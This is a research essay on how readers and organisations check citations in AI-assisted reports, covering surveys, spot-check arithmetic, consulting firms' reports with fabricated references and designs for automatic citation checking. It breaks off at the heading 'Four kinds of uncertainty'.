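Academic researchers have more training in using sources than most readers, and more to lose from citing a false one. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, many of them in AI and computer security, and received 94 valid responses. It reports that 41.5 per cent of authors copy references without checking. That figure combines the 27.7 per cent of respondents who said they had rarely pasted a BibTeX entry (a block of code with a paper's title, authors and year) without checking its content and the 13.8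 per cent who said they had often done so. An author who does this may still have read the paper closely and only get a detail such as the year wrong.

Researchers in the same survey also reported how often they do the most demanding kind of check, verifying that a paper contains the claim they attribute to it. Of the 84 who answered, 57 per cent said every time, 24 per cent most of the time, and 17 per cent only for critical claims.

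They were less careful with other people's references. Xu and colleagues report that 23 of the 30 who had recently reviewed papers for leading conferences (76.7 per cent) did not check the reference list carefully. Eighteen skimmed it and five ignored it. Half of the 30 had rarely or never clicked on a link in a submission's bibliography to see whether the paper existed. Reviewers inside firms have also missed false references.

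People probably overstate how carefully they check sources. Xu and colleagues suspect this happened in their own survey, in which 65 of the 75 people who used AI tools said they always verify a reference from one, even when it looks perfect. John Q recalls a survey in which 40 per cent of academics admitted to citing papers after reading only the abstract, and he thought the other 60 per cent were lying. In Xu's survey, 45 per cent said they would cite a paper from its abstract or title if they couldn't get the full text.

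In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied trust in AI-written literature reviews, which are similar to AI research reports. Their tool, CoSLR, drafts a review in stages and waits for a researcher to approve each one. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

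Islam and colleagues take the 22 high ratings to mean that about a third of users would accept the tool's output unchecked. But the question was about trust rather than reliance, and they didn't observe whether anyone checked. The study is better evidence that people disagree about how much checking such a report needs. Of the participants who identified as researchers, 30 per cent gave high ratings, compared with 43.5 per cent of the others, but chance could explain the gap.

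People who trusted CoSLR more also expected it to save them more time. The correlation was modest (0.30) and may reflect only a general liking for AI.

### When skipping a check makes sense

The GPT-5 reports that Venkit and colleagues audited each had about 142 statements, with 1.4 citations per statement, or roughly 200 citations. If it takes three minutes to open a source, find the passage and judge it, checking all 200 would take ten hours. Most of the experts who tried the first version of OpenAI's research tool for Understanding AI thought a person would need at least ten hours to write something comparable. A full check could therefore use up all the time the report saved. It would be quicker to check all the claims that cite the same source together, since each report listed only about 18 sources.

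Even confirming that references exist can be slow. Xu and colleagues used software to look for invalid references in published papers, and a team of 16 people needed about a month to review the 2,530 it flagged. These were the hardest cases, because the software had already failed to find a match, and the team double-checked each one. Only 739 were invalid, so most of the work went into references with nothing seriously wrong.

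Checking a claim is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Checking a claim is worthwhile when pdL > c, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the time lost by acting on the wrong claim, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose that one claim in five is wrong and a three-minute check catches 80 per cent of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if acting on an error would waste more than 3 / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 19 minutes. If only one claim in 20 is wrong, the threshold rises to 75 minutes.

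The share of sources a reader opens doesn't show by itself whether she relies on a report too much, because some errors matter more than others. A slip in a background paragraph that a colleague would correct in a minute isn't worth looking for, but a wrong price in a bid that would take two days to redo is worth checking for at either error rate. If she opens three sources out of 100, and they support the three claims that could do serious damage, she may have checked enough. In Fok and Weld's terms, her strategy can be sound even if some of the other 97 claims are wrong.

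However, her estimate of the error rate has to be roughly right. If she believes that only one claim in 100 is wrong, the threshold for a three-minute check is more than six hours, and she will check almost nothing. If the true rate is one in five, she won't find out, because she isn't opening the sources. Overconfidence can therefore persist until an error causes visible trouble.

The formula also fails when someone else bears the loss. An analyst who pastes an unchecked figure into a memo saves three minutes, but her client may lose far more, so skipping the check can make sense for her and still be a bad decision overall.

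### What a spot check can show

A reader can estimate the error rate by checking a few claims at random and judging the rest of the report by the result. Small samples often miss the problem. If a report has 100 claims and 20 are bad, the chance that five random checks find none of them is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The first fraction is the chance that the first claim she picks is good, the second is the chance that the next one is good too, and so on. The table gives the chance of finding nothing wrong for different numbers of checks.

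| Bad claims in 100 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 77% | 58% | 32% |

Nearly a third of readers who check five claims in the worse report will find no bad claims. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one, a reader needs 13 checks if the report has 20 bad claims, and 45 if it has 5. At three minutes per check, 13 checks take about 40 minutes and 45 take over two hours.

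Checking a few claims and finding no errors is still some evidence that a report is reliable. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that 5 or 20 of a report's 100 claims are bad. If she checks five claims at random and all are good, the chance that only 5 are bad rises to about 71 per cent. After ten good claims, it is about 86 per cent. Many people would probably feel surer than 71 per cent after opening five good sources in a row.

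These figures assume that every check catches the error. Suppose that all 20 bad claims cite a page that doesn't support them, but only 5 of those pages are on the wrong subject. A reader who checks only each page's topic can notice only those 5, so her chance of finding no errors in five checks rises from 32 to 77 per cent. The audit by Onweller and colleagues suggests that this is a realistic worry, because it found the pages to be on topic far more often than it found the claim in them.

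The figures also assume that the reader picks citations at random, but people don't click at random. Another commenter on John Q's post quoted a study of 16 million links by Ahrefs, which makes tools for website owners. Of all the links ChatGPT cited, 2.38 per cent led to a missing page, compared with 1.01 per cent of the links people clicked. People who judged ChatGPT's links by the ones they clicked would have thought them more reliable than they were. A reader can avoid this by numbering the citations and using a random number generator to pick which to check.

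### Checking what a decision depends on

Checking a random sample of claims gives an estimate of how many are wrong, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected. Suppose a homeowner's decision to buy a heat pump depends on three claims in a report of 100, about the price, the yearly saving and the size of a government grant. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is only 51 per cent. If she checked ten claims at random, she would miss all three 73 per cent of the time. Checking just those three would take about nine minutes at the earlier rate, and she could spend 15 minutes on each and still finish within an hour.

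She can't judge the rest of the report from those three claims, though, because prices and grants change more often than the explanation of how a heat pump works. If she plans to use the rest, or to send the report to a neighbour, she also needs to check some claims at random.

Islam and colleagues similarly suggest saving the most demanding checks in a literature review for the stages where an error does the most damage, such as deciding which studies to include. The 17 per cent of Xu's respondents who verify only critical claims may already be doing this, if they can tell which claims are critical.

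Careful users also check a source more or less thoroughly depending on how they will use it. John Q is content with abstracts for a literature survey, but a scientist who commented on his post would also skim the methods, the results and the main figure, and thought that the minimum check depends on the field and the question. An abstract usually shows what a paper claims to have found, but it is less likely to mention that, for example, a 30 per cent saving comes from a handful of unusual houses.

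Readers sometimes have to check beyond the page that the report cites. One commenter described an AI tool that flagged an odd word in an old book on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. She compared the text with scans of the printed book, found that the scanning software had misread a letter's accent, and reported the error. In another case, a tool warned her that it could find no support for a claim outside Wikipedia, and she concluded that she would have to read a printed book to settle the matter.

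Readers who know part of a subject can also start by checking whether the report includes something they already know, as Evans and Kucharski did. This takes a minute or two, doesn't require opening any links, and can expose an omission.

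## Published reports whose false citations passed review

A reader who doesn't open a report's sources may assume that someone else did, especially if the report carries the name of a large firm. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found false references in reports by Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the Big Four accounting and consulting firms. Each report showed signs of AI use, and none of the firms caught the errors before publication. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations by GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, exposed the last three cases in the table.

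| Report | Intended readers | Published | Exposed | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, on welfare penalties | Australian government | 14 August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | An academic and a newspaper |
| Deloitte Canada, on health workers | Government of Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 2025 | A local news outlet |
| EY Canada, on loyalty schemes | Potential clients | Late 2025 | May 2026 | GPTZero |
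| KPMG, on AI and customer experience | Businesses | October 2025 | June 2026 | GPTZero |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | Potential clients | 2024 to 2026 | 2026 | GPTZero |

### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Deloitte repaid only the final instalment, not the full sum, as the business magazine Raconteur reports. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing that the repayment was A$97,587, or 22 per cent of the price, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

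Three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, a DEWR official emailed the firm a list of faults in the footnotes. Three links led to a "page not found" error, and stray spaces had broken several more. In the emails, which DEWR later released, the official called these "formatting issues". DEWR published the report online six weeks after delivery.

Eight days later, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* wrote to DEWR after hearing from a welfare academic. Deloitte had attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, citing one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under an invented title. The following week the journalist asked about a passage Deloitte had quoted from "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, the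 order has no such paragraphs, and the quoted words do not appear in it.

DEWR staff then looked up the references one by one. In the first 44 footnotes of one of Deloitte's two documents, they marked 32 of 45 entries accurate and 13 for review. They could not find four of the sources. Some of the other faults were minor, such as wrong dates or a citation that swapped the first names of an article's two authors. A reader who spot-checked a few of these footnotes could easily have found nothing wrong.

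Deloitte told the Finance Department that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had approved AI only for analysing computer code. That September, DEWR complained in a letter that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte (2025) apologised again in an October letter from its Australian chief executive, who admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By then the firm had issued a corrected version after a review under its chief risk officer. The notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a second round of corrections in February 2026.

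### Invented papers in health policy

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, a province short of nurses and doctors, for nearly C$1.6 million. The plan went unchallenged for six months until the *Independent*, a news outlet that covers the province, checked its references. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, writes that the outlet found Deloitte had drawn on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they never did. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Raconteur reports at least four nonexistent sources.

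Deloitte Canada told *Fortune* that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations". It said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report, and that correcting those citations did not affect the findings.

The US government's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report also cited studies that do not exist. According to GPTZero, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed formatting issues. The DEWR official used the same phrase about Deloitte's broken links a few weeks later.

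### Reports that advertised the firms

EY Canada published its 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes to market its cybersecurity services, and credited it to two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero judged that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to nonexistent sources, and Raconteur reports that four more were doubtful. The writers valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page and gave the same figure for unused points alone on another. They cited a McKinsey report that does not exist for the second claim. GPTZero found the same reference, word for word, in a blog post from six months earlier, so EY's writers or their AI tool probably copied it from there without looking for the report.

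EY took the report down and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. The firm told reporters that the report had no connection to client work, according to The Indian Express.

KPMG's report on AI agents and customer experience had 45 citations, all in a section of case studies from different countries. GPTZero counted 5 as accurate, 28 as distorted versions of real sources, usually with a reworded title, and 12 as too vague to trace. It then checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims they were cited for, and judged that 12 did, 7 partly did and 14 did not.

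Accurate references did not always support the claims they were cited for. GPTZero labeled only one of the 5 accurate references as fully supporting the text, compared with 11 of the 28 distorted ones. Correcting the titles in KPMG's list would therefore have made the list look better but left the case studies no more accurate. In one case study, KPMG described AI agents that recommend journeys for a Japanese railway company, but cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

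UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed a KPMG report's descriptions of their use of AI, according to The Indian Express. KPMG withdrew the report seven months after publishing it. It said it expects staff to follow its AI guidelines, which include having people validate content and verify sources.

Only four of the citations in PwC Middle East's four reports meet GPTZero's definition of a fake. More often, the link leads to a real page that does not contain the claim. PwC's own researchers in the United States also found this failure most often when they audited AI-written reports. In one report, PwC Middle East wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars and cited the International Energy Agency. The figure in the agency's report is 3.58 million, and GPTZero suspects that the 13 million came from a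 chart of cars sold. In another report, PwC Middle East claimed that four governments use a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages mentions it.

The *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings in an article that *The Irish Times* reprinted. PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" but did not explain how the errors got in.

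### Who looked up the references

The writers, their reviewers and the clients saw a long reference list but did not look the sources up. Few individual readers open sources either, but a firm that sells a report for hundreds of thousands of dollars can afford to check them. The DEWR official who tested links came closest to catching the errors, but that test could not have exposed the invented books, because the footnotes citing them had no links.

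The people and organizations named in the reports could most easily recognize the errors. Crawford and Tomblin Murphy knew what they had written, and UBS knew how it used AI, so an email to any of them before publication would have exposed the error. When a false claim names nobody, or a real source doesn't support the sentence citing it, no one is as well placed to notice. Such errors are probably more common in published reports than the exposed cases suggest.

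### The limits of these cases

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false citations, and it ends its investigations by inviting readers to try its tool. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* describes an email that a communications firm sent journalists to promote the EY case, with a subject line that called the report "72% AI-generated". According to Raconteur, GPTZero's software had estimated a 72 per cent chance that AI wrote the whole text, not that AI wrote 72 per cent of it.

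GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that its citation checker is more than 99 per cent accurate. In the KPMG investigation, GPTZero explains that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms because it flags anything it can't verify online, so a member of staff checks the results by hand. GPTZero classed one article in EY's list as hallucinated but noted that the publisher might have removed it, so the count of 16 could be slightly too high.

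Anyone can look up a reference, though. The *Financial Times* and the companies in KPMG's case studies reached similar conclusions without relying on GPTZero's software. The evidence that the references were bad is much stronger than the evidence about who or what wrote the text.

It is also unclear whether any of these reports came from an AI research agent. Deloitte admits to using AI for citations, but that could have been an ordinary chatbot that wrote footnotes without searching for sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system behind KPMG's report as unconfirmed. One of PwC's links contains a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, but a person could have copied the link into their own text. Another of PwC's reports dates from October 2024, four months before OpenAI launched its research tool. The cases are therefore evidence about how organisations review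 cited text, and only indirectly about AI research reports.

These cases also can't show how common false citations are. GPTZero searched for reports that had them, and calculating a rate would require the number of reports that didn't.

### A rate from medical journals

The best available rate of fabricated references comes from an audit of biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software checked each reference in 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 against the database record for its identifier. When the two did not match, it searched four databases for the title. The researchers called a reference fabricated if none of them had it.

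They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025, and to one in 277 for papers from January and early February 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. Newspapers more often quote a twelvefold increase in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, and then to 56.9.

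The software's precision was 91 per cent, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. If those mistakes were spread evenly over all the papers, they would come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, more than a third of the 2023 figure but a small part of the latest one. Software errors therefore can't easily explain the rise. The true rate could also be higher, because precision doesn't account for fabricated references that the software missed.

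The steep rise began in 2024, about when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear. But Topaz and colleagues could not tell which papers involved AI, and they say the rise could also have come from changes in which journals the archive includes or from more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and carried the names of real urologists, so peer reviewers would have had to search for the titles to discover that the papers did not exist.

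Even at the latest rate, the software found no fabricated references in more than 99 per cent of papers. Over the whole period, about one checked reference in 24,000 was fabricated. Baethge and Jergas estimate that one quotation in six in medical journals misstates its source, so a reader of medical papers is far more likely to meet a real source that does not fully support the claim than an invented one. The fabrication rate can't be applied to consultants' reports, which seldom go through peer review, or to the output of research agents.

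### Whether anyone acted on a false citation

Both Deloitte firms maintained that their recommendations still held despite the errors, and DEWR agreed. None of them is neutral, since Deloitte had a reputation to protect and DEWR had chosen Deloitte. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a critic replies that nobody can trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". Deloitte's position is plausible for the parts of the review that rest on computer code and interviews. DEWR had a separate reason to act. Austaxpolicy notes that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had found that same August that cancelling people's payments under the system was unlawful.

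Deloitte defended the report by saying it could correct the references without changing any recommendations. If so, the recommendations never depended on those references, and officials who took the footnotes as evidence for the advice were mistaken about its basis.

The false citations in the Newfoundland plan are the most likely to have done damage, because Deloitte used invented papers to work out which measures were worth their cost. Paoli does not trace any spending to those analyses, and the province changed government that October. It would be hard to prove that a minister chose one programme over another because of the analyses.

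People also relied on the firms' reports by repeating what they said. More than 60 Australian newspapers carried a *Canberra Times* article that cited EY's report, and trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's. In medicine, other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, according to Topaz in HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on EY's report. If such an answer cited EY, the citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, because EY did publish the figure.

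## Designs that make claims easier to check

Telling ordinary readers to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much if even firms with large budgets don't look up their own references. Designers can instead make each check quicker, or have software find bad citations before anyone reads the report. The evidence on these designs comes from studies of short answers and articles, except for one study of Chinese legal research reports.

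### What experts found hard to check

The metrics in DeepTRACE are based on a usability study that Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) describe in *Search Engines in an AI Era*. They recruited 24 people who had a doctorate or were studying for one, 3 for a pilot and 21 for the main study. In 90-minute video calls, participants thought aloud while comparing Google Search with one AI search engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You.com's YouChat). They asked technical questions from their own fields, then questions about public debates, such as why zoos should or should not exist.

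The researchers sorted the participants' complaints into 16 kinds.

| Part of the system | Complaint | Participants (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Too little detail | 21 |
| Answer | Only one side of a debate | 19 |
| Answer | Overconfident wording | 16 |
| Answer | Simplistic writing without critical thought | 14 |
| Citations | The source does not support the statement | 21 |
| Citations | Points picked selectively from a source | 19 |
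| Citations | Claims without a citation | 18 |
| Citations | No explanation of why the system chose a source | 15 |
| Sources | Too few | 19 |
| Sources | Some listed but never used | 13 |
| Sources | Untrustworthy kinds of source | 12 (of 20) |
| Sources | Several with the same content | 12 |
| Interface | No way to select or remove sources | 17 |
| Interface | The system guesses the context instead of asking | 17 |
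| Interface | Verifying the answer is extra work | 14 |
| Interface | Unfamiliar citation format | 12 |

The counts measure how many people raised each complaint, not how often the systems failed. Addressing one complaint can also make another worse. Most participants wanted more sources, but one said that five paragraphs with 300 sources would not help her, because she would have to check each one.

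Participants opened an average of 1.7 sources on questions that leaned against their own opinion, compared with 0.5 on questions that leaned towards it. Making checks quicker may therefore help least with claims that readers already want to believe.

The study led to 16 design recommendations. Several concern what the system writes, such as giving both sides of a debate, cutting filler and admitting when a search finds no answer. Others are meant to help people check the answer, including interactive citations, a clear distinction between what a source contains and what the model added, and more human control over the process. The metrics cover nine of the recommendations but none about the interface, which software can't judge from an answer's text. A system could therefore score well on every metric and still be tedious to check.

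Copilot already showed a sentence's source when users hovered over it. Participants liked this, and one thought it would lead more people to check. However, Copilot's users opened the fewest sources, 0.8 per question compared with 1.1 for YouChat and 1.3 for Perplexity. Only seven people used each system, so the difference may be due to chance. The hover text may also have told some Copilot users enough that they didn't need to open the source.

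### Citing a passage instead of a page

An ordinary citation links to a whole page, and the reader has to find the relevant sentence. A system can instead cite a specific passage by storing the sentences it relied on along with the page's address. When the reader clicks the citation, the system scrolls to those sentences in the source and highlights them. It can also show the passage beside the claim, so the reader can compare the two without leaving the report.

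Some products already do part of this, such as OpenAI's research tool with its passage citations and Asta with its excerpt cards.

A quoted passage helps readers check a claim only if it reproduces the source's words. *EVis+* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring geoscience data, includes an audit of 1,338 passages that the tool displayed as quotes. Software could match 92.7 per cent of them to the literature, but only 24.1 per cent matched word for word, while 41.9 per cent differed slightly and 26.8 per cent were paraphrases. A reader who mistakes a paraphrase for a quotation is checking the model's claim against the model's own wording.

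Ordinary software can easily prevent invented or altered quotations. The model can point to a passage for the software to copy from the source, or the software can search the source for the quoted words and reject any quotation it can't find. Neither method requires a language model to judge whether a quotation is accurate.

### Passages compared with explanations

A system could also have a language model explain why a source supports a claim, which is quicker to read than a passage from the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared such explanations with passages. They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online panel and asked each to judge 15 short AI answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30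 per cent of the answers contained deliberate errors, which the researchers had generated with a model and edited to look like the correct answers.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 54. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. The third saw a model's explanation without the article or the paragraphs.

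| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

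The two calculated rows follow from the figures above them. Accuracy counts the right answers people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance counts every answer they accepted. If c is the share of wrong answers that a group caught, then

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2c − 1)

For the explanation group the difference is −0.057, so c is about 0.40.

Overall accuracy barely differed, and chance could explain the gaps, but the kinds of error differed greatly. People who read explanations accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. That makes explanations a poor choice for finding errors in a report, even though they are quick to use. Based on these figures, a person would catch about 17 wrong answers an hour with explanations, 17 with the full article and 26 with passages. These rates are rough because the recorded times cover only correct judgements.

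The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, which put its explanations at an unusual disadvantage. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. Explanations might mislead fewer people if the model were asked for the case for and against each answer, which Irons and colleagues suggest testing.

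The study also excluded data from people who hadn't opened the supporting material often enough, so the results show what happens when people look at a passage, not whether putting one beside a claim gets them to look. The articles were also short. Finding the right paragraph by hand would take much longer in a 40-page paper, so passages should save more than the 13 seconds they saved here.

### Listing claims with their evidence

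One sentence in a report can contain several claims, and different sources may support different parts of it. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that separates these claims. A reader who clicks a cited sentence sees a list of the claims in it. Selecting a claim shows how many passages support or contradict it across all the sources the answer cites. The reader can then read the passages, open one highlighted in its source, and see a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.

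The prototype also shows when a source only repeats another. If the passage cites an earlier study, the reader can expand it to see excerpts from that study. This makes it easier to follow the chains of copied citations that John Quiggin complained about.

In the test, 15 doctoral, medical and master's students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with the prototype and ten minutes examining another with ChatDOC, a program that answers questions about papers and links to passages in them. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewrites an average score for factual correctness of 4.13 with the prototype and 3.07 with ChatDOC. With the prototype, the students opened source passages a median of 20 times.

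This is good evidence that the design helps people understand a disputed claim, but checking a report with 100 claims would still take almost 17 hours at ten minutes per claim. The prototype is also too slow for existing products, and the researchers looked up some of the sources by hand. The academic search tool scite already offers a simpler feature, which, according to Kambhamettu and colleagues, sorts citations into supporting and contrasting ones.

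The list of evidence includes only sources the answer cites. If an agent missed the best studies against a claim, the count of contradicting passages would be misleadingly low.

### Having a second model test each citation

Software can check a report's citations before publication so that readers don't have to. It extracts each citation with the claim it is meant to support, then fetches the source. A second model judges whether the source supports the claim. The writing model is given the claims that failed and can find a better source, weaken the claim or delete it. Anthropic's CitationAgent instead finds where to place citations in a finished report.

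For CompareDR, Wu and colleagues wrote a prompt that requires the checking model to give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Extra sources can show that a claim is true, but they don't change the verdict on the original citation. The model must use only the passages supplied, not its memory, and report when they are inadequate. It may combine several cited sources, so a sentence doesn't fail just because its two figures come from different pages.

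Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested automatic revision on 72 Chinese legal research tasks. They scored every cited law or case from 0 to 1 on three questions:

- Existence (E): can the checker find the law or case, and is a cited law still in force?
- Fidelity (F): does the report describe it accurately, including its conditions and exceptions?
- Applicability (A): does it support the claim for which the report cites it?

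The trust score is the average of the products over all N citations in a report:

Trust = (1/N) × Σ(E × F × A)

Suppose a report cites a real law that is in force (1), leaves out a key condition (0.5) and stretches the law to cover a case it only partly fits (0.5). Multiplying these gives the citation a score of 0.25. A citation that the checker can't find scores 0, however well the report describes it.

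The researchers started with reports by a Qwen model that could search for laws and cases. They then told a model either which citations didn't exist or everything the checker had found, and had it revise the reports. The last column, Support, measures how much legal authority a report supplies, whether or not its citations are reliable.

| Version | Trust | Existence | Fidelity | Applicability | Support |
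|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Revised for existence only | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Revised with all findings | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

Removing invented citations did not fix the report's errors in describing or applying real sources. Full revision reduced those errors too, but support fell by about 13 per cent from its original level. Some of the lost authority was presumably bad, but a lawyer might prefer a report that keeps a doubtful case with a warning to one that silently leaves it out.

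The gain in trust is probably somewhat inflated, because the same checking method guided the revision and scored the result. If the checker wrongly objected to a sentence and the model changed it, the score could rise without the report improving. But the checker was fairly good. In an audit of 837 judgements, a legal expert chose the same label about 90 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also found a rank correlation of −0.92 between the number of references and trust, where −1 would mean that systems with more references always had lower trust scores. The correlation covers only nine systems or settings, four of which use the same Qwen model with different search tools. Trust is an average, so a longer list doesn't automatically lower it, but the citations in the longer lists were worse on average.

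When the researchers added case search to the Qwen model's law search, trust fell from 0.80 to 0.74. The change in what the model cited may explain part of the drop. It had cited only 4 cases across all its reports without search tools, but it cited 146 with case search, and using a court case properly requires matching its facts and reasoning to a new situation. A system can also score well by avoiding this difficulty. A report with no citations gets a perfect trust score of 1.0, and Farui, a legal product, had the highest trust score of any system but covered less than half of what the tasks required.

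### Claims that need judgement

A citation checker may work well on facts it can look up and badly on conclusions that go beyond them. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem with data instead of cited sources. They wrote an article about the film industry from a dataset of 1,724 films. Of the six claims they included for readers to check, three were true, two were misleading, and one couldn't be settled with the data. The 22 participants had a browser extension with an automatic checker, a chatbot, a data table and a tool for drawing charts.

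The checker wrote and ran code on the data, then gave a verdict. The researchers compared 79 of its verdicts with the participants' own.

| The claim was | Checker correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The checker's failure on one claim shows a weakness, but five verdicts are too few to show how common it is. The misleading claims provide more evidence. Most of the mistakes involved a sentence that correctly said dramas had the highest average rating and concluded from this that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Code can confirm the rating, but someone still has to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

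The participants did only slightly better, and they could see the checker's verdicts, so some of their mistakes may have come from the checker. Their average confidence across all their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. The checker ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old, and a newer model might have caught the faulty conclusion.

Many participants tried to test the checker. They turned to the chart tool 55 times after an automatic check, and one participant stopped using the checker after it made a mistake. A few compared one AI tool with another instead of going back to the data. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues found that people who struggled with charts had to depend on AI tools they trusted less.

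### Whether a "verified" mark would mislead

A mark next to each claim that has passed a check would itself be a surface cue. The CSIRO study suggests the mark could be a strong cue, because explanations there raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers but not in the supporting material.

But how much the mark harms readers depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and an automatic checker deletes 15 of the wrong ones. A reader who never opens sources now accepts 5 errors instead of 20, so she is better off even if the mark makes her too confident. A careful reader who would have caught 15 errors herself also ends up with 5 if she stops checking, and she saves hours. She is worse off only if the checker is worse at finding errors than she is, or if it misses the ones that matter most to her.

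The results could well be worse if the checking model makes the same errors as the writer. A checker that repeats 8 of the writer's 20 misreadings and catches three quarters of the other 12 would leave 11 errors, all marked as checked. None of these studies measures how often a checker repeats the writer's mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, models could recognise planted falsehoods when checking was their only task, but a second agent checking the finished reports still missed some.

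Some tests don't depend on a model's judgement. In LegalCiteTrust, for example, software looks up each cited law in a database to see whether it exists. A label that names the test, such as "quotation found in source", would imply less than "verified" and make clear that the reader still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

### What a passage leaves out

A passage can support a claim that the next paragraph heavily qualifies. If the model that writes the report also chooses the passage, it may pick the one most favourable to the claim. In the usability study, 19 of the 21 experts complained of selective use of sources.

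In the CSIRO study, people who saw passages instead of the full article mostly erred by rejecting right answers. They rejected about 16 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for people who had the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have said no when the passages didn't contain enough information to decide. This underreliance would be a nuisance in a report whose conclusions draw on many parts of a source. But a search formula chose those passages by matching words, so the result may not apply to passages that a model selects to support its own claim.

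Showing passages that contradict a claim beside those that support it reduces the problem, provided the software finds the contradicting ones. In the attribution gradients study, eight students included both kinds of evidence in a rewritten claim, and six of them did so with the prototype. Opening a passage inside its source also helps, because readers can then scroll through the rest of the page. Six of the 15 students clearly read beyond the excerpt they had opened.

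## Designs that show how uncertain a report is

Some doubts remain even after a checker has removed the worst citations. A source may be unclear, studies may disagree, or the agent may have searched in the wrong places. A report that shows these doubts can help readers decide which claims to check and how much to trust the rest.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

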